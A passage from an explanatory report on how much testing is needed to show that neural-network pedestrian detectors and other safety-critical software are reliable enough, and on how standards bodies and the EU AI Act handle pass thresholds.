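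Longer recordings add little, because at a correlation of 0.5 a sequence is never equivalent to more than two independent frames, however long it is. If the 10,000 frames came instead from 5,000 sequences of two frames each, they would be equivalent to about 6,700 independent frames.

Public data sets are small by this measure. If each of the 1,000 scenes in nuScenes counts as one trial, perfect results on every scene would show only that a network's failure rate is below 0.3% per scene. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings as trials in their 2026 lidar experiment, they had too few to confirm their results.

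Kläs and colleagues name correlation between images as a threat to their stop-sign calculation but do not account for it. They accept up to 148 misses in 100,000 images. If those images came in sequences of 20, with a correlation of 0.5 within each sequence, they would provide only as much information as about 9,500 independent images, and the same method would accept only about 40 misses.

### Butler and Finelli on flight software

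The same arithmetic applies to software that controls aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. A computer at that limit fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, which is more than a million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

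The two NASA researchers then examined two possible shortcuts. One was to remove bugs and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, removing six bugs lowered the failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If the trend continued, reaching the requirement would mean removing 23 bugs, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

The other shortcut is to let several separately written programs vote. Suppose each fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they instead failed together once in 10 million hours, a team could test for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the failures were independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than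 independence would predict. A car with two detection channels has the same problem.

Butler and Finelli assume a constant failure probability per input. If that probability changed over time, testing would take even longer. But their argument concerns failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, so it does not rule out testing for less demanding requirements. It also leaves an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If a computer receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testing for the same requirement would take only 1.3 years.

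This exception matters for pedestrian detection because critical encounters are rare. Replaying 300,000 encounters of one minute each takes 5,000 hours, while meeting that many in ordinary driving would take 30 million hours. But the testers first need 300,000 encounters that represent real ones, and collecting those by driving would take the same 30 million hours.

### Littlewood and Strigini on prior belief

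Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with test results. They showed that if an observer has no useful prior knowledge and a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

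t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of surviving another 9,000. To be 95% sure that it will survive the next 1,000 hours, we would need to have seen it run for 19,000 hours without failure.

The formula assumes a constant failure rate and tests that resemble actual use. Littlewood and Strigini argue that 1,000 hours of testing add very little to a claim about a million hours, so nearly all the confidence has to come from prior knowledge. They accept that strong prior knowledge could justify strong claims, provided it has a scientific basis. They do not claim that very reliable software is impossible, and they mention telephone switches that have been down for only minutes a year.

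According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, the strictest level, but elsewhere acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### Kalra and Paddock on test driving

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied these ideas to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

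The distance depends on what the test is meant to show:

| What the fleet must show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no events in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Rate 20% below the human rate | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

All these figures use 95% confidence. The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test will succeed if the cars really are 20% safer. Kalra and Paddock mention that carmakers sometimes use 50% confidence for components. At that level, the 275 million miles would fall to about 64 million, so the choice of confidence level also affects whether a system passes.

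The calculation assumes that the vehicle and its failure rate stay the same and that the human rate is known exactly. It covers cars that can drive anywhere, so a service limited to certain roads would need a different benchmark. Large improvements can still be demonstrated in a feasible number of miles. At the injury-crash rates that Waymo reports for its cars and for human drivers, fewer than two million miles would probably be enough to show that the cars have a lower rate.

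Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that test driving cannot demonstrate a low death rate before release has held up well. Waymo's fleet had covered 271 million driverless miles by June 2026, almost the distance their simplest calculation requires, but it did so in public service, after release. Those miles can also be treated as a single test only if every software version was equally safe.

### What weakens a large test

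A test with enough encounters can still produce the wrong result if some conditions are underrepresented. Suppose that 10% of critical encounters happen at night, but only 300 of the 30,000 test encounters do. If the detector misses nobody, the upper bound on its miss rate at night is 1%. Night encounters could then contribute 0.1% to the overall miss rate, ten times a threshold of one in 10,000. Abrecht and colleagues consider it very difficult to sample data as varied as sensor data in a properly random way. They add that an ageing sensor can change the data even if traffic stays the same.

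Label errors limit how low a miss rate testers can demonstrate. If one label in 1,000 is wrong and might hide a dangerous miss, as in the stop-sign calculation, testers cannot show a miss rate below one in 1,000, even with a billion images. To show a lower rate, they would have to check the labels more carefully before collecting more data.

Developers also weaken a test by repeating it. A detector exactly at the threshold has a 5% chance of passing. If a team tries 20 such versions and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Versions tested on the same images tend to make similar errors, which lowers this figure, but adjusting the network after studying its failures raises it again. The team can avoid the problem by reserving unseen recordings for a single test of the final version.

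Synthetic images make it easy to test a detector on large samples, but the results only measure its performance in the simulator. If the detector misses nothing in a million simulated encounters, the upper bound on its miss rate is three in a million for the kinds of encounter the simulator can produce. If one real encounter in 1,000 contains something the simulator cannot produce, such as an unusual reflection on a wet road, the detector might fail in all of those. The cautious bound for real traffic is then about one in 1,000, and further simulation will not lower it.

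Earlier test results may no longer count after an update. Retraining can change a network's response to any input, so a version that corrects one kind of miss may introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much a bad correction can increase the failure rate. A strict tester would therefore restart the test after every update, and a company that updates its software every month might never complete one.

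Test results also go out of date even when the network stays the same, because signs and traffic change. Kläs and colleagues therefore let the chance of use outside the intended conditions grow with time. They count all such use as failure, so a component that cannot detect it would exceed its failure limit of 0.002 once that chance passed 0.002, even if it recognised every ordinary stop sign.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

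Developers usually know something about their system before road testing starts. This knowledge may come from simulation, experience with similar products, or separate verification of a simple backup system. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use it to reduce the amount of testing.

Ordinary Bayesian methods require a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Engineers seldom know that much, so they often choose a distribution that is mathematically convenient. Zhao and colleagues warn that this choice adds unjustified assumptions, which can determine the result when the test produces few or no failures. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a single statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the detector misses at most one pedestrian in 100,000", and uses the least favourable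 prior distribution consistent with it.

If a test contains no failures, the least favourable distribution has only two possibilities. Either the detector just meets the developers' goal ε, or it is just worse than the threshold p. With a prior confidence θ that the detector meets the goal, the confidence after n encounters without a miss is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ).

Suppose the goal is one miss in 100,000 and the threshold is one in 10,000. The number of encounters needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on the prior:

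| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Encounters without a miss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,000 |
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 80% | 17,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | None |

Developers who have good reason to be 90% confident before testing that a detector meets the threshold can reach 95% confidence with less than a third of the 30,000 encounters that the rule of three requires. This Bayesian 95% is not quite the same as the rule of three's, because it is the probability that the detector meets the threshold, while the rule of three ensures that a detector that doesn't meet it would pass the test at most 5% of the time.

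The advantage can disappear after one miss. The method then also requires a lower limit on the miss probability, because a single miss counts more heavily against a detector that should almost never fail. With a lower limit of one in a million and 90% prior confidence, the developers need about 54,000 encounters, compared with 47,000 in the ordinary calculation.

The method reduces the amount of testing, but the developers have to justify the 90%. A good track record could help. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n earlier projects, an observer with no other knowledge should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes would give exactly 90%. However, each of those eight detectors would need evidence of a miss rate of at most one in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 encounters without a miss. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simple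 safety subsystems are a better source of confidence, because engineers can verify them by conventional methods. But a subsystem that stops the car safely is useful only if it receives a signal that the detector has missed a pedestrian.

Researchers are extending the method to updates and new locations. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) presents a conservative Bayesian method that combines evidence from before and after a change, so developers need less new evidence. The paper criticises the common practice of either keeping all the earlier evidence or discarding all of it. In a simplified example, a test requires 30,000 encounters without a miss, and a developer has 20,000 from before an update. If the developer can justify counting half of them, the test requires another 20,000 instead of 30,000. Whether half is justified depends on how much the update changed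 the network.

### Testing by scenario

Random driving mostly produces easy encounters, so testers can save time by staging the difficult ones. They divide critical encounters into scenarios, measure the miss rate in each, and weight it by exposure, the share of real encounters that belong to the scenario:

overall miss rate = sum over scenarios of (exposure × miss rate).

Suppose that 1% of critical encounters involve a partly hidden pedestrian at night, and that the detector misses one in a hundred of these pedestrians. This scenario then contributes one miss per 10,000 critical encounters. Testers would need about 100,000 critical encounters in random driving to see ten such misses, but only about 1,000 if they staged the scenario.

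This greatly reduces the testing needed for a weakness that engineers already suspect, but the testers still need a low upper bound on the miss rate in the other 99% of encounters. To show that these contribute no more than another one miss in 10,000 encounters, they need almost 30,000 encounters without a miss, unless they can argue that the detector is reliable in easy conditions.

The evidence also includes the exposure weights. If hidden pedestrians at night make up 3% of critical encounters instead of 1%, their contribution to the overall result triples, even though the test results stay the same. A scenario missing from the list has a weight of zero, however often it occurs. Testers must also vary the staged encounters enough to represent the scenario, because 1,000 runs with the same mannequin behind the same van may provide only as much evidence as a few independent trials.

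### Runtime uncertainty estimates

If a runtime monitor like the one in the stop-sign example catches a share d of the misses in time for the car to slow down, the rate of misses without a warning is

miss rate × (1 − d).

A monitor that catches three quarters of a network's misses would let the network miss four times as many pedestrians for the same risk. That rate is hard to prove. If a test produces ten misses and the monitor catches all of them, the 95% lower confidence bound on its catch rate is 0.05^(1/10), or 74%, just short of three quarters. If the test produces no misses, it provides no evidence that the monitor catches any.

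A better network therefore makes its monitor harder to assess. With a credit of 74% and a limit of one unwarned miss in 10,000, the network is allowed to miss about one pedestrian in 2,600. At that rate, testers need about 26,000 encounters to collect the ten misses, nearly as many as they would need to test the network and monitor together. Runtime monitoring can thus make the car safer, but it does little to reduce the testing needed to prove it. Testers can collect misses faster with deliberately difficult images, but then they have to assume that the monitor recognises ordinary misses equally well.

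The tests must also include false warnings. A monitor that reports uncertainty in every frame catches every miss, and the car never gets anywhere.

### Staged release and safety performance indicators

Tests before release cannot establish how often the rarest failures occur, so Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot projects and regulations that change as evidence accumulates. A developer might start with 100 cars that each drive ten hours a day. At one critical encounter per 100 hours, the fleet would have ten encounters a day. After 300 days, 3,000 encounters without a miss would support a limit of one miss in 1,000. The developer could then expand to 1,000 cars, which in another 270 days would bring the total to the 30,000 encounters without a miss needed to support a limit of one in 10,000.

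A small fleet limits the harm while engineers respond to a problem. If they need a month to find and correct a dangerous weakness, 100 cars will have another 300 critical encounters in that time, and 1,000 cars will have 3,000. At a miss rate of one in 1,000, the smaller fleet would miss an average of 0.3 of these and the larger fleet an average of three. Staged release does not reduce the number of encounters needed to show that a threshold is met, and those encounters involve members of the public who have not agreed to take part.

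Developers can react sooner if they monitor events that are more common than accidents. A safety performance indicator (SPI), as UL 4600 calls it, is a measurement with a limit, used to check whether a claim in the safety case still holds once the system is in operation. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs to detect a pedestrian in the road from at least about 23 metres away, so its developer could count detections at shorter distances.

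Suppose there are 100 late detections for every complete miss. A threshold of one miss in 10,000 then corresponds to one late detection in 100, which 300 encounters without a late detection would support. If there are only ten late detections per miss, the same 300 encounters support no more than one miss in 1,000. In the first case, counting late detections instead of misses reduces the evidence needed a hundredfold, but the claim then depends on the ratio between them, which is hard to measure because complete misses are so rare. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in disengagements (when a human driver takes over from a test car) useful for planning but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims.

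Some failures leave no trace in a perception system's own output. If a car first detects a pedestrian at 10 metres, software can go back through the earlier frames and find that she was already visible at 30 metres. If the car never detects her and she steps out of the way, nothing in the neural network's output shows that she was there. To find such misses, an operator needs an independent reference, such as a lidar or people who review randomly selected recordings, and that reference also misses some objects.

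ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles in use to check earlier risk estimates and find new risks. The results can change a threshold as well as show whether the car meets it. If critical encounters occur more often than assumed in the risk budget, for example, the threshold becomes stricter, and a detector that passed before release may no longer meet it. A developer could also use the results to relax a threshold soon after failing to meet it, so the developer and the regulator should agree before release which findings can change the threshold and which require taking the cars off the road.

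## What standardisation bodies can settle

Separate agreements between developers and regulators could leave every product with its own metrics and limits. Willers and colleagues proposed a more general remedy in 2020. Developers often cannot calculate a threshold, they wrote, so engineers should collect knowledge and consolidate it in standards that define "suitable processes, practices and thresholds". A process is a series of steps a developer must follow, such as analysing hazards before collecting test data. A practice is an agreed way to carry out a step, such as a rule for counting missed pedestrians. Standards committees have made the most progress on processes and are now working on practices. Judging by the published scopes of their projects, they still leave most thresholds for neural networks to developers.

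### Processes for cars, machinery and aircraft

In early 2020 carmakers had ISO 26262 for faults and a preliminary version of ISO 21448 for output insufficiencies. ISO/PAS 8800 has since added a process for AI components, built around an assurance argument. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026. The committee had listed a two-part PAS as its successor but abandoned that project, and on 7 October 2026 the committee registered two projects for full International Standards.

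Part 1 of ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* will define the vocabulary for the new ISO 8800 series. Part 2 will contain a safety life cycle and general requirements for any AI technology and any application. More detailed requirements, for example for machine learning, are left to later parts, which ISO does not appear to have registered yet. A limit on missed pedestrians would be too specific for Part 2, so if the series ever includes one, it will probably be in a later part. ISO normally gives a project up to three years, so Part 2 might appear in late 2029, almost ten years after Willers and colleagues made their proposal.

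Even a shared vocabulary would be useful. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, note that engineers have no common list of neural network limitations. ISO/PAS 8800 groups properties such as robustness, predictability and fairness, while ISO/IEC TR 5469 has a different list that includes domain shift and diversity. The researchers checked eight standards and technical documents, as well as the EU AI Act, against five known limitations and concluded that these documents do not fully cover them. Two teams that follow different documents may therefore test different properties and both report that their network is robust.

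For machinery and other industries, ISO and IEC are preparing TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, it will contain requirements on processes, methods and system designs, for use with existing functional safety standards. It also covers conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, such as the motion detector that backed up the person detector at Fraunhofer IKS. BSI says a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series. Manufacturers will be able to claim compliance with it, unlike with TR 5469. Progress has been slow here too. ISO and IEC registered Part 3, which contains examples, in May 2024, and the vote on its committee draft closed in April 2026.

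Aviation separates the process from the numerical safety target more clearly. The standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the United States, have worked since 2019 on ED-324/ARP6983, a joint process standard for aircraft products that use machine learning. The standard does not have to set how safe an aircraft must be, because certification guidance for large aeroplanes already limits each type of catastrophic failure to about one in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot demonstrate such a rate, so most of the confidence has to come from the process.

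### Practices for measuring and reporting

On 2 June 2026, ISO began two Technical Reports on practices for cars. The planned TR 25026 is titled *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The planned TR 25016 will apply ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases, as BSI's stop-sign example does. Technical Reports cannot contain requirements, so if TR 25026 suggested a miss rate, a developer could cite it in a safety case, but an assessor could not fail another developer for ignoring it.

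European committees are working on documents with more force. CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has drafted a standard on evaluating computer vision, prEN 18281. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence — Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems* (2026), the draft defines evaluation methods, explains how to select and interpret them, and sets requirements for implementing the metrics. These requirements could remove the differences in matching rules that earlier gave one network miss rates of 15%, 6% and 3%, but only if every evaluator has to use the same rule.

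A companion draft, prEN 18288, classifies the tasks that computer vision systems perform. The classification matters because a metric for one task may be meaningless for another. An emergency braking system can use a network that draws boxes around pedestrians or one that labels every pixel as "person" or "not person", but the two networks' scores are not comparable. JTC 21 is also writing accuracy requirements for AI in all sectors, in a series that CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes.

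Committees could also settle choices that have no single correct answer. Willers and colleagues give the example of a threat model, an assumption about what an attacker can do to a network, and expect that standards might define suitable ones for particular fields. Each developer currently has to choose and justify one because none applies by default. A committee might decide, for instance, that a car's network must cope with stickers on a stop sign but need not cope with an attacker who changes individual pixels inside the camera. Willers and colleagues consider the second attack improbable because the attacker would need access to each car.

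The table gives the status of the main drafts and whether they set values that a network must reach.

| Document | Subject | Latest step | Pass values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 8800-1 | Vocabulary for AI safety in cars | Registered 7 October 2026 | None in its scope |
| ISO 8800-2 | General requirements for cars | Registered 7 October 2026 | None in its scope |
| ISO TR 25026 | Methods and metrics for cars | Begun 2 June 2026 | Cannot require any |
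| ISO TR 25016 | Use cases for ISO/PAS 8800 | Begun 2 June 2026 | Cannot require any |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 | Functional safety and AI | In development | None in its scope |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Comment period closed 6 January 2026 | None in its scope |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating computer vision | Enquiry opened 19 March 2026 | None in its scope |
| prEN 18288 | Classifying vision tasks | Enquiry opened 23 April 2026 | None in its scope |

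The dates for the European drafts come from the Serbian standards institute (ISS, 2025) for prEN 18229-2 and from CEN's records for prEN 18281 and prEN 18288, which CEN plans to publish in March and November 2027. A scope is only a summary, so a draft could contain a number that its scope does not mention.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality evaluation guidelines for AI systems* (TS 25058) explicitly omits exact metrics and thresholds because they vary with the nature of each system. Supporters of assurance arguments raise the same objection to fixed numbers. It is convincing for a document that covers everything from chatbots to medical scanners, but much weaker for one that covers only emergency brakes. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025) has a narrower subject but still presents metrics and validation by collision rate as example solutions, so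 developers can choose others.

### The AI Act's duty to set thresholds

European law requires some developers to choose thresholds whether or not a standard supplies them. Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, who are usually the developers, to test a system before it goes on sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The Act gives no values, so the provider must choose both the metric and the threshold. For example, the provider of a person detector for a factory might specify that the detector may miss at most one approaching worker in 10,000, with a confidence level of 95%, which the Act does not prescribe either.

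A provider who must define the threshold in advance can still choose one that her prototype already meets. Another part of Article 9 limits this freedom by requiring her to judge the remaining risk acceptable. She would therefore have to defend a very lenient threshold, although the Act does not say how much risk is acceptable.

Harmonised standards are meant to fill in such details. The European Commission requests them from the European standards bodies and cites the finished standards in the Official Journal. A manufacturer that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which it has requested standards, including risk management, accuracy and robustness. Each cited standard will have an annex that links its clauses to the Act.

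Wolny and colleagues point out that the Commission's request does not specify how detailed the standards must be. JTC 21 could probably satisfy the request with a standard on how to choose and justify a threshold, without naming one. The drafts on accuracy and computer vision seem to be moving toward this approach. CEN lists prEN 18281 as not yet harmonised, so it gives no presumption of conformity.

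The duty in Article 9(8) does not apply directly to the car's pedestrian detector. As adopted in 2024, the Act treats vehicles, trains and aircraft separately because they already have their own approval systems. The Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new rules under those systems. The Act applied more directly to medical devices and machinery, so an eye-screening system like IDx-DR or a detector that stops a robot arm could fall under the duty.

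For machinery, standards can affect whether the duty in Article 9(8) applies. Wolny and colleagues explain that a safety component counts as high-risk only if an independent body has to assess it before sale. A person detector might need such an assessment only if no harmonised standard exists for it or if it continues to learn while in use. Under the rules as they stood in 2025, a committee that completed a standard for person detection could therefore have released some manufacturers from the duty. Whether this protected workers better would depend on whether the standard itself set an adequate threshold.

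The deadlines for high-risk AI have also moved. Under the original timetable, as described by the JRC, the Commission's research centre, providers had two years, until August 2026, for listed high-risk uses and three years for AI in regulated products. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If CEN keeps to its timetable, prEN 18281 will appear well before then.

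### Hardware failure targets in ISO 26262

Car engineers already have common numbers for electronic hardware. ISO 26262 assigns each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, based on the severity of the possible harm, how often the situation occurs and whether the driver can control it. For example, Pavlitska and colleagues consider a late response by a network harder to control than a needless manoeuvre, because the driver has no time to intervene. Failure of the brakes at high speed would typically receive level D, the strictest. The standard gives these targets for random hardware failures:

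| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | Below 10⁻⁷ | At least 90% | At least 60% |
| ASIL C | Below 10⁻⁷ | At least 97% | At least 80% |
| ASIL D | Below 10⁻⁸ | At least 99% | At least 90% |

Some of the values for levels B and C are recommendations, and level A has no targets. At the limit for level D, a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year would together have four failures a year that violate a particular safety goal, such as keeping the brakes working.

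The single-point fault metric measures the share of the hardware's total failure rate that comes from faults that are harmless on their own or controlled by a safety mechanism. If a brake controller's parts fail at a combined rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, a metric of 99% allows faults to cause danger directly at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. The latent-fault metric concerns faults that do no harm until another part fails too. It measures the share of the remaining faults that are safe or that the car or driver detects.

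Under ISO 26262, a manufacturer may set these targets using the values in the table, or derive its own from field data or calculations for similar designs that engineers already trust. The standard does not derive the targets from an accepted number of deaths, and it states that the values have no absolute significance and serve mainly to compare a new design with existing ones. Engineers can still work with them because they can estimate a circuit's failure rate by adding up the rates of its parts. Handbooks list these rates for resistors, chips and other parts, and manufacturers can update them from repairs and laboratory tests.

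The precedent is encouraging for supporters of common thresholds, because a committee agreed on useful numbers without proving they were the right ones. But it is limited, because the targets cover only random hardware failures, not software.

A neural network also lacks several features that make hardware data reusable:

- Two identical chips usually wear out at different times, but two copies of a network miss the same pedestrian if they receive the same image. A new kind of scooter could cause failures throughout a fleet on the same day.
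- A chip's failure rate depends mainly on conditions such as temperature and voltage, which engineers can measure, whereas nobody can list all the conditions that affect a network's miss rate.
- Replacing one resistor leaves the failure rates of the other parts roughly unchanged. Ullrich and colleagues argue that retraining a network for a specific task changes its behaviour so much that earlier proofs become obsolete.
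- A car can often detect a broken circuit, whereas a missed pedestrian may leave no trace in the network's output.

ISO 26262 also allows a "proven in use" argument for a component with a long record in the field. For level D, the component needs about 1.2 billion hours of service without a potentially dangerous incident, and the manufacturer must not have changed it in any way that affects safety. The figure follows from the same calculation as the rule of three, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ incidents per hour and 70% confidence:

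−ln(0.30) / 10⁻⁹ = 1.2 × 10⁹ hours.

At an average of 25 mph, Waymo's 271 million driverless miles took about 11 million hours, less than a hundredth of what the argument requires, and the software changed during that time. A standard that copied the hardware rules would therefore require evidence that no driverless fleet can currently supply. A committee could instead copy the general approach by starting from products that people already trust and choosing numbers that make new products comparable to them.

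### How committees could build up to common thresholds

Willers and colleagues do not explain how to turn collected knowledge into a threshold. Other researchers and committees have proposed individual steps. Hoss wants evaluators to state their matching rules, Kalra and Paddock recommend regulations that change as evidence accumulates, and ISO has a project on analysing crashes after release. The sequence below combines these ideas and adds further inferences. Its numbers are illustrative.

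A committee would have to begin by defining the metric. For an emergency brake, the metric could count missed critical encounters instead of missed frames. The definition would need to specify when an encounter becomes critical, how late a detection may be and whether pedestrians hidden behind vehicles count. prEN 18281 may provide part of this, but the meaning of "critical" depends on the car's speed and brakes, so a committee for road vehicles would have to define it.

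Reporting rules could follow before anyone agreed on a pass level. A developer might have to publish

- the number of encounters, and how many of them came from separate recordings;
- the number of misses in each main condition, such as darkness or rain;
- the decision threshold and software version;
- the estimated rate of label errors;
- the results for groups such as children and wheelchair users.

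An outsider could use these figures to recalculate the miss rate under different assumptions, and to see whether the developer had counted 100,000 frames from 50 recordings as 100,000 independent tests.

The committee would also have to choose a confidence level. To support a limit of one miss in 10,000 encounters at 70% confidence, the level used for proven-in-use hardware, a detector must complete about 12,000 test encounters without a miss. At 95% confidence, it must complete about 30,000. A detector with a miss rate of exactly one in 10,000 has a 30% chance of passing the shorter test and a 5% chance of passing the longer one. Without an agreed confidence level, two countries could adopt the same threshold and accept very different detectors.

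#### Pooling data between companies

Companies would benefit most from pooling data about traffic, because these data do not depend on any one company's neural network. Suppose five companies each drive 2,000 hours and each record 20 critical encounters. Each company alone can estimate the frequency of such encounters only to within about 45%. Together they have 100 encounters and can estimate it to within about 20%. They could also combine crash records to find out how often an undetected pedestrian dies at a given speed.

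Pooling test results is more difficult. If five different detectors each complete 6,000 encounters without a miss, the 30,000 encounters together support an average miss rate below one in 10,000. But one detector could be much worse than the average. If it missed one pedestrian in every 2,000 encounters and the others never missed any, the average would still be one in 10,000.

The companies could instead pool their recordings and test each detector on all 30,000 encounters. This would provide evidence about each product separately, as long as the recordings suited its sensors. Willers and colleagues note that even a different camera position or angle can affect a network, so a recording from a lorry may be a poor test of a small car's detector. An independent body would have to keep the recordings secret and replace them regularly, as with any hidden test set.

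Common methods for assessing accidents are already under discussion. ISO's *Road vehicles — Retrospective safety performance assessment for Automated Driving Systems* is a working draft on how to assess automated vehicles after release, and is due to become a Technical Specification with recommended best practices. If operators adopted it, regulators could compare fleets without correcting for different crash definitions, such as those that made IIHS and Waymo hard to compare in San Francisco. The project does not set an acceptable crash rate, and it excludes questions of ethics.

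#### Provisional limits for narrow uses

A committee could then try out a threshold where mistakes would do less harm. For example, a shuttle that runs on one route by day at no more than 20 km/h can stop within about 5.4 metres, assuming a half-second delay and a deceleration of 6 m/s². Suppose one in 100 missed pedestrians would die at that speed, instead of the one in ten assumed in the worked risk budget. With the other inputs unchanged, the shuttle could miss one pedestrian in 10,000 critical encounters, and a test would need about 30,000 encounters without a miss instead of 300,000.

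The limit should apply only to shuttles that match this description. An operator that wanted to drive at night or at 40 km/h would need new evidence and probably a different limit. Setting a limit for one kind of vehicle in one ODD partly answers the objection that one number cannot suit every system. It would also mean many separate limits if manufacturers kept finding new uses.

A provisional limit needs a fixed date for revision. ISO reviews its International Standards at least every five years, which is slow for software that changes every few months. The committee could schedule an earlier review after two years or after the pooled fleet has driven a set number of hours.

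The standard, like a developer's agreement with a regulator, should specify in advance what evidence can change the limit. New data on encounter frequency or injury severity could justify a change, but not the failure of current products to pass the test. A regulator could still choose to accept more deaths, but it would have to change the accepted accident rate openly.

Ullrich and colleagues want open standards and regulations that are guidelines without legal force, so that companies can try new methods. This makes sense for definitions and test methods, which researchers are still improving. For pass levels, though, voluntary limits can be as undemanding as the American braking promise. One compromise would be to keep the limit voluntary during the trial period but require every developer to report its result.

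### Who should decide what risk is acceptable

Even a well-organised committee may lack the authority to choose the accepted accident rate. ISO's definition of unreasonable risk refers to society's moral concepts, and camera engineers have no special knowledge of these. Pedestrians bear much of the risk from emergency brakes, but few know that the committees exist. Manufacturers have strong reasons to send experts, because the committees' decisions affect which products they can sell and at what cost.

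Critics have questioned JTC 21, the committee behind the AI Act's standards, on these grounds. In a case before the European Ombudsman, a complainant who had studied AI standardisation had asked the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on the committee. The concern is plausible even if every expert is honest. Suppose five manufacturers have detectors that miss one, two, three, five and ten pedestrians per 10,000 critical encounters. A limit that all five can support would have to allow ten misses.

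Cost keeps many outsiders from checking the result. ISO (2024) sells ISO/PAS 8800 for 227 Swiss francs, and DIN charges €140 before tax for the 58-page draft on computer vision. A carmaker can easily afford these prices, but a cyclists' group that wanted to examine a safety case might have to buy half a dozen documents.

OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) discusses this problem alongside the Malamud case. Public.Resource.Org, founded by the campaigner Carl Malamud, and the Irish group Right to Know had asked the European Commission for free access to four harmonised standards on toys. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified their disclosure, because harmonised standards form part of EU law. ISO/PAS 8800 is not a harmonised standard, so the ruling does not make it free.

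Writing standards quickly conflicts with broad participation. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures for the AI Act's late standards. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that small groups of already active experts would finish key drafts. CEN and CENELEC could then publish a draft without the usual formal vote if it received a positive vote at the public enquiry. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the measures could damage consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

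CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) defends the measures as exceptional and temporary. The enquiry stays open to all national members and stakeholders, and where the formal vote is skipped, the committee will address their comments in the next version. That delay may be acceptable for a badly worded definition, but if a comment showed that a threshold was ten times too lenient, manufacturers could sell products that met only the weak limit until the revision appeared.

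CEN and CENELEC still hold some formal votes. The vote on EN 18286, a standard on quality management for the AI Act, closed on 11 June 2026. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality website, lists it among 18 publications by JTC 21, with another 35 in development.

Defenders of committees can point out that the public cannot sensibly choose a miss rate without expert help. A parliament that demanded "95% accuracy" would probably overlook the difference between accuracy per frame and accuracy per encounter, and the result might be worse than having no number. Experts from competing companies also have an interest in exposing assumptions that favour their rivals. In ISO, national standards bodies cast the votes, so no company can approve a standard by itself.

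Outsiders have some ways to take part. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* explains that countries had 12 weeks to vote and comment on that draft. JTC 21's 17 partner or liaison organisations, including ETUC and the consumer body ANEC, can also submit comments. BSI's *Artificial Intelligence — Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems* let British readers see the draft and comment online, but at one point during the enquiry the page showed no comments. A right to comment has little effect if the people most at risk lack the time or knowledge to use it, so public funding for independent experts would probably help more than another comment page.

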